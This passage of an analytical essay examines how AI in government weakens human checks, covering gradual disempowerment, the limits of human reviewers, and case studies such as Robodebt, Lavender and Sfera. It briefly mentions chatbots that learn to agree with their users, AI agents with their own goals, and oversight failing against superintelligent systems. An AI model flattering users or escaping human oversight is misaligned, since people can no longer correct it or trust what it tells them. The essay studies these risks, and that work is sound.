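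Critics reply that voters don't give a president authority to break the law. An order to stop paying benefits to a disfavoured group would normally pass through lawyers, managers and payment staff, any of whom could ask for written legal advice, alert an inspector, refuse or resign. If an unlawful order needs 20 officials and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 88 per cent. If software reduces the number of officials to two, that chance falls to 19 per cent. Real officials influence one another, and a president can replace one who refuses, but a refusal can still delay the order and alert a court.

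Officials are an unreliable check, as Robodebt showed. Some warned that income averaging was wrong, but more senior ones hid the legal problem from Cabinet. Officials who can refuse an unlawful order can also stall a lawful one. The critics' argument is strongest where an order could take away someone's income or liberty before a court can hear the case, and much weaker where officials merely prefer the old policy.

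Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders worry more about who supervises the software. In *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, they argue that DOGE used AI to consolidate power while the administration fired independent inspectors general and left it unclear who was responsible for DOGE's actions. They don't oppose government use of AI, which they think could speed up disability claims by doing a first review of the documents. With working inspectors, an agency could make decisions faster while employees could still report their concerns to someone.

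Suppliers can refuse too. Government Executive reported that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wouldn't let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the administration then ordered federal agencies to drop its products. Critics think the order shows how easily a president can replace a supplier that objects. The administration's supporters can answer that software companies aren't elected.

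The same disagreement affects what the American case can show about democracies. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, while Freedom House still rates it Free and the EIU recorded only a small decline. The Medicare trial contains evidence for both views. An agency bypassed Congress, according to Congress's auditors, and continued the trial. But a lawsuit forced the agency to release embarrassing records, and voters then gave control of Congress to the party that had tried to repeal the trial.

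## How human oversight is lost, and what regime type changes

A president who needs 20 officials to carry out an order has some reason to care what those officials will accept. Governments likewise need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and those people can strike, resign or mutiny if a government treats them badly enough.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who introduced the concept of gradual disempowerment in 2025, argue that AI could remove this restraint without a coup or a rogue machine. Goldstein and Salib dispute the argument in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), but quote its main claim about governments, that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Elections could continue throughout, and citizens could become unnecessary without anyone ever voting for that, through steps that might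 each look sensible, such as replacing retiring clerks with software.

Suppose a state collects 100 billion euros a year, 80 billion of it from workers' wages and spending. If half the workers strike for a year, the state loses about 40 billion. If AI companies later supply most of the revenue and workers only 20 billion, the same strike costs the state 10 billion. (The figures are invented and leave out the companies' own losses.) The government can then afford to wait out the strike, even if the workers are just as angry.

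This has some historical support. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research arguing that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which strengthened ordinary people against autocratic elites. If factory work helped bring about democracy in this way, replacing workers with machines might help undo it.

Citizens of a democracy can influence their government by voting and by being useful to it. In an autocracy, people get most of their influence from being useful, so the same automation takes away a larger share of it.

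### Would voters prevent it?

Goldstein and Salib think voters would protect themselves. If AI took most jobs, nearly everyone would want the government to tax AI and share the proceeds, because people don't want to starve. People with money to spend would also remain the economy's main customers, so companies would still have to produce what they want.

They also reject the comparison with oil states that the claim about taxes relies on. In the theory of the "rentier state", a government can neglect its citizens because its income comes from outside the domestic economy and it needs only a few people to collect it. Taxes on AI would come from domestic companies, whose owners could refuse to pay or stop production. Even if one private company owned all the AI, its owners would have few votes, so an elected government could easily tax or seize the company.

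This is a good explanation of why an elected government would tax AI companies, but it gives less reason to expect that the government would still obey the election result once its offices and army had few people left who could refuse an order. Goldstein and Salib cite a theory in which elites accept democracy because they fear revolution. They concede that a ruler without that fear would have no special reason to share wealth. They suspect that cheap, powerful weapons or AI agents with their own goals would keep rulers worried, but neither is a reassuring safeguard.

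Their argument also assumes a liberal democracy, and people in China can't vote for a party that promises to share the profits. They acknowledge that politics might work very differently if the government owned a single dominant AI, and an autocracy that builds its own systems could come close to that situation.

Laws might still protect people for a while after they lose influence. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) accepts this, but argues that institutions that protect the weak by making conflict costly will last only while that cost is large compared with what AI can produce. Laws protect young children, who can neither vote nor strike, but adults who can do both make sure governments enforce those laws.

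### Control through aligned AI

Losing direct control over decisions is not necessarily bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI could govern better if it were aligned (reliably did what people wanted). On this view, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) considers how humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without controlling AI directly, as a taxi passenger chooses the destination without driving.

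An AI agent may be perfectly aligned with a minister and still ignore the law, the voters or the family applying for a residence permit. In a democracy, voters and applicants can at least argue in public about whose wishes the system should follow. In an autocracy, a system that does what the ruler wants is working as intended. Better alignment would keep the ruler from depending on a system with the wrong aims, but it wouldn't give anyone else more control.

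*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge. They sometimes can, but Australia took almost three years to stop Robodebt after newspapers first reported the scandal, even though the system simply averaged incomes. Correcting a system that few people understood, in an office that had lost its experienced staff, would probably take longer.

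### Can people understand, reverse and challenge a decision?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer a more practical test for loss of control. They ask whether people can understand how an AI system decides, whether the government could take the task back, and whether anyone can effectively challenge a decision.

A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Robodebt's rule was easy to understand, but individual appeals couldn't stop the scheme. A government could also explain every decision and hear every appeal, yet have no staff left who could do the work without the software.

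Wuttke and his colleagues expect a "failure by success", in which an AI system works well at first, so the government uses it more widely and lets its own expertise decline. Citizens welcome the faster service and notice the loss of control only later.

They tested part of this idea on 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Officials did the work in some descriptions, and AI did it with clear benefits in others. The rest described AI with the same benefits but added a paragraph about one of the three risks. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control, each from 1 to 7.

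| Description | Average sense of losing control |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | about 4.5 |
| AI, hard to understand | 5.43 |
| AI, hard to reverse | 5.43 |
| AI, hard to challenge | 5.36 |

The description that mentioned only benefits raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71 but also made people feel less in control. Describing any of the risks lowered trust below its level for human officials, and about two-thirds of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

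People felt less in control even when they read only good news. This is more interesting than the unsurprising finding that people worried about a danger after reading a paragraph about it. The experiment measured how much control people felt, though, which can differ from how much control anyone has. It also can't show whether people in an autocracy would react in the same way. Even if they did, their government would have less reason to respond.

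### The emperor's secretaries

Leaders can also lose control while still signing every document. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) traces this problem through Imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but couldn't read everything or see conditions across their territory, so power passed to the people who handled their information.

Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the others became too frightened to contradict him. Tang emperors had palace eunuchs carry urgent military messages because the civil service was slow. The eunuchs gradually began to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it couldn't affect his decision.

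The founder of the Ming dynasty abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for himself. This left far too much paperwork for one person, so secretaries began to attach a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the draft with a stroke of the brush, but if he rejected it, somebody had to work out a new answer.

Niu finds modern counterparts in chatbots that learn to agree with their users, search tools that choose which documents a user sees, and language models that write the first draft. The Ming case seems especially relevant to autocrats, because the emperor became dependent on his secretaries by refusing to share power with a minister. A ruler who uses AI to bypass disloyal officials could become dependent on it in the same way. The Emirates' Cabinet is already adopting software that analyses policies and recommends decisions.

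An elected leader is just as short of time. But, as Harari argues, newspapers, courts and opposition parties can bring bad news by other routes. These routes help only if the leader acts on the news. Niu cites Robodebt as automation that shielded the Cabinet from the harm the automation was doing, but this overstates the software's role, because officials hid the legal problem.

Niu also looks for a modern pattern in data on ten democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's online public services had improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there the following year. An increase of 0.1 on the UN's 0-to-1 scale for these services went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. Niu suggests that efficient administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them, but accepts that they may just have fewer failures. The evidence is weak,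 because there are only 80 observations and the result is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The data also include no autocracies, so they can't show whether regime type makes a difference.

### What a human reviewer can catch

Governments usually respond to such worries by promising that a person will check the AI's output. Niu cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people tended to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicted it.

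But in three later experiments on government decisions in the Netherlands, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023). In one experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them more alert to discrimination.

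Reviewers may not be especially trusting of machines, but they can still miss errors for lack of time. Suppose an official has eight hours to approve 100 decisions, five of which are wrong, and a proper check takes 30 minutes. The official has time to check only 16. If the wrong decisions look like the rest, the official will find fewer than one of the five on average, even though the agency can truthfully say that a person approved all 100.

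In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He thinks such rules can make matters worse, because they make a faulty system look safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid blame. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human review works, and get public approval before using it.

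Some human review works, though Green is right to ask for evidence. In Dane County, judges made better bail decisions than the risk tool would have made alone, and doctors in Texas apparently reversed many of the Medicare trial's initial refusals. These reviewers had the training and authority to disagree with the software, and at least some information beyond its answer.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, attribute lost accountability to how people design an AI system and the office around it. They want clear lines of human responsibility, staff who can verify that the AI is working, and no AI where it would weaken an agency's legitimacy or long-term stability. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law, which lets legislatures delegate to agencies with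 more expertise. The law limits an agency's task and requires it to give its real reasons, so a court can check the process even when it can't judge the technical answer. Caputo adds that AI might be easier to inspect than human officials.

These proposals are sensible for a country with independent courts. An autocrat could adopt much of the design, and might want to, because a ruler also needs to know whether the software works. But the records would go to the ruler, and citizens might never see them.

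Schmitz and Bryson also warn that AI could make a bureaucracy less able to resist extreme policies, because officials with different moral views correct one another. In the earlier example of an unlawful order, there was an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 officials would refuse. If 20 copies of the same AI model replaced them and all responded alike, the chance would be 10 per cent, the same as for a single official. Designers could train the model to refuse such orders every time, which would be better than relying on officials to refuse. But whoever can train the model to refuse can probably also remove that training, and would have to persuade far fewer people than if 20 officials had to carry out the order.

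All these checks become harder as AI becomes more capable. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar mental abilities. Courts, parliaments and auditors can normally act as separate checks because one may notice what another has missed. If none of them could follow a superintelligent system's reasoning, they could all fail together. Current welfare and court software is nowhere near that point, and much of it is simple enough to check by hand.

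### Six systems in six countries

If regime type strongly affects how governments use AI, systems in autocracies and democracies should look different. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, expected such a difference. They followed six systems through ten stages, from the original idea and its public justification, through purchasing, design, testing, launch and oversight, to current use. They looked in each one for features that enable authoritarian practices, such as escaping oversight or singling out minorities.

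| System | Where | Main use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number plate cameras | United States | Policing | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Policing | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Dismantled |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Military targeting | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing | Expanding |
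| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments by facial recognition, also policing | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues found no clear division between democracies and autocracies. Systems in both combined data from many sources, operated in legal gaps, or had safeguards that users ignored. American police had to record why they searched Flock's data, but often gave reasons too vague for an auditor to use. According to investigative reports, Israeli analysts spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender had identified, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that targets meet legal requirements. Russia exempts police and intelligence work from its limits on biometric data, and by 2022 police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

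The shared features are good evidence that elections alone don't keep AI under control. But similar features can have very different consequences. The American and Chinese systems both link many databases, but only the Chinese one supports the mass detention of an ethnic minority.

The choice of systems also limits what the study can show about ordinary administration. Sania and colleagues selected systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and most of the six serve the police or the military. Democracies often accept more secrecy and weaker oversight in those areas than they would for pensions or loans. SlimmeCheck is closest to the welfare cases, though it was meant to find suspicious applications, not to set payments.

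SlimmeCheck is also the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. Amsterdam ended it after bias audits, citing tests in which it had performed worse than the existing process. One case can't prove that democracies correct mistakes better, and the American and British systems are still growing. But Sania and colleagues looked mainly for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later research. They could therefore have missed a difference in how governments respond when a system goes wrong, and courts, auditors and newspapers should matter most in that response.

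### A state too strong or too weak

Oversight can also fail because the state can't govern. Bullock and colleagues build on the economists Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that can match people at all kinds of decisions, could push a country out of the corridor on either side. The state might become so good at watching and controlling people that society can't resist it. Or companies, criminals and other groups might gain so much from AI that the state can no longer enforce its laws or provide basic services.

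*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to score countries' histories on both kinds of strength. It places China where the state is too powerful, the United States and Britain inside the corridor, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo near the bottom on both measures. These results match the economists' book, but the models may have learned them from it, so they are weak independent evidence.

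In a capable autocracy, the more likely danger is a state that becomes too strong for society to control. China already has the databases and officials to use AI more widely, and few independent bodies that could stop it. Democracies face this danger too, particularly where an executive can replace reluctant officials faster than courts or parliament can react.

The risk of a state becoming too weak to govern seems to depend more on money and skills than on regime type. A poor democracy or autocracy may buy a system that only a foreign supplier can repair. In rich democracies, control may also pass gradually to private companies. Flock's cameras belong to various police forces, businesses and residents' associations, and Sania and colleagues found that this divided ownership makes the network hard to regulate or shut down. A strong autocracy can more easily take over a troublesome company,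 but it can still depend on the few engineers who understand the system.

A country could also face both dangers at once if a ruler controlled citizens through AI but lost control of the AI or the people who run it.

### When rivals don't wait

Competition between states could make their domestic incentives matter less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI should replace human operators, and that refusing to adopt it may look irresponsible. As the systems take on more work, they become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully.

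In the delegation formula, this pressure raises the cost of keeping people in charge. In the earlier invented figures, the machine cost an elected government 15 euros more per case than officials did when the decisions affected politically influential people. For an autocrat's sensitive decisions, the difference was 5 euros plus the dependence risk. Either government would switch to the machine if it thought that moving more slowly than a rival cost it more than this difference, and would then delegate decisions it had good reasons to leave to officials.

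This is plausible for air defence or cyberattacks, where a delay of seconds can matter. It is much less plausible for housing benefit, where taking another week to assess a claim doesn't put a country at a military disadvantage. Governments do compete over budgets, investment and prestige, and the Emirates' wish to be first shows that this competition can influence civilian offices. But a government usually has time to test a benefits system before using it.

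A state that replaces soldiers with machines because it fears a foreign rival also loses people who might refuse to fire on a crowd at home, whether or not it meant to. An elected government could do this with broad public support, and a later government might inherit the machines.

Rival states might each benefit from insisting that the other keep people in control of its weapons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A human operator may disobey a catastrophic order, and human control helped to prevent nuclear war in the past. An agreement to keep people in control would serve democracies and autocracies alike, but inspectors would find it hard to enforce, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds can look much the same in the records as one who really decides.
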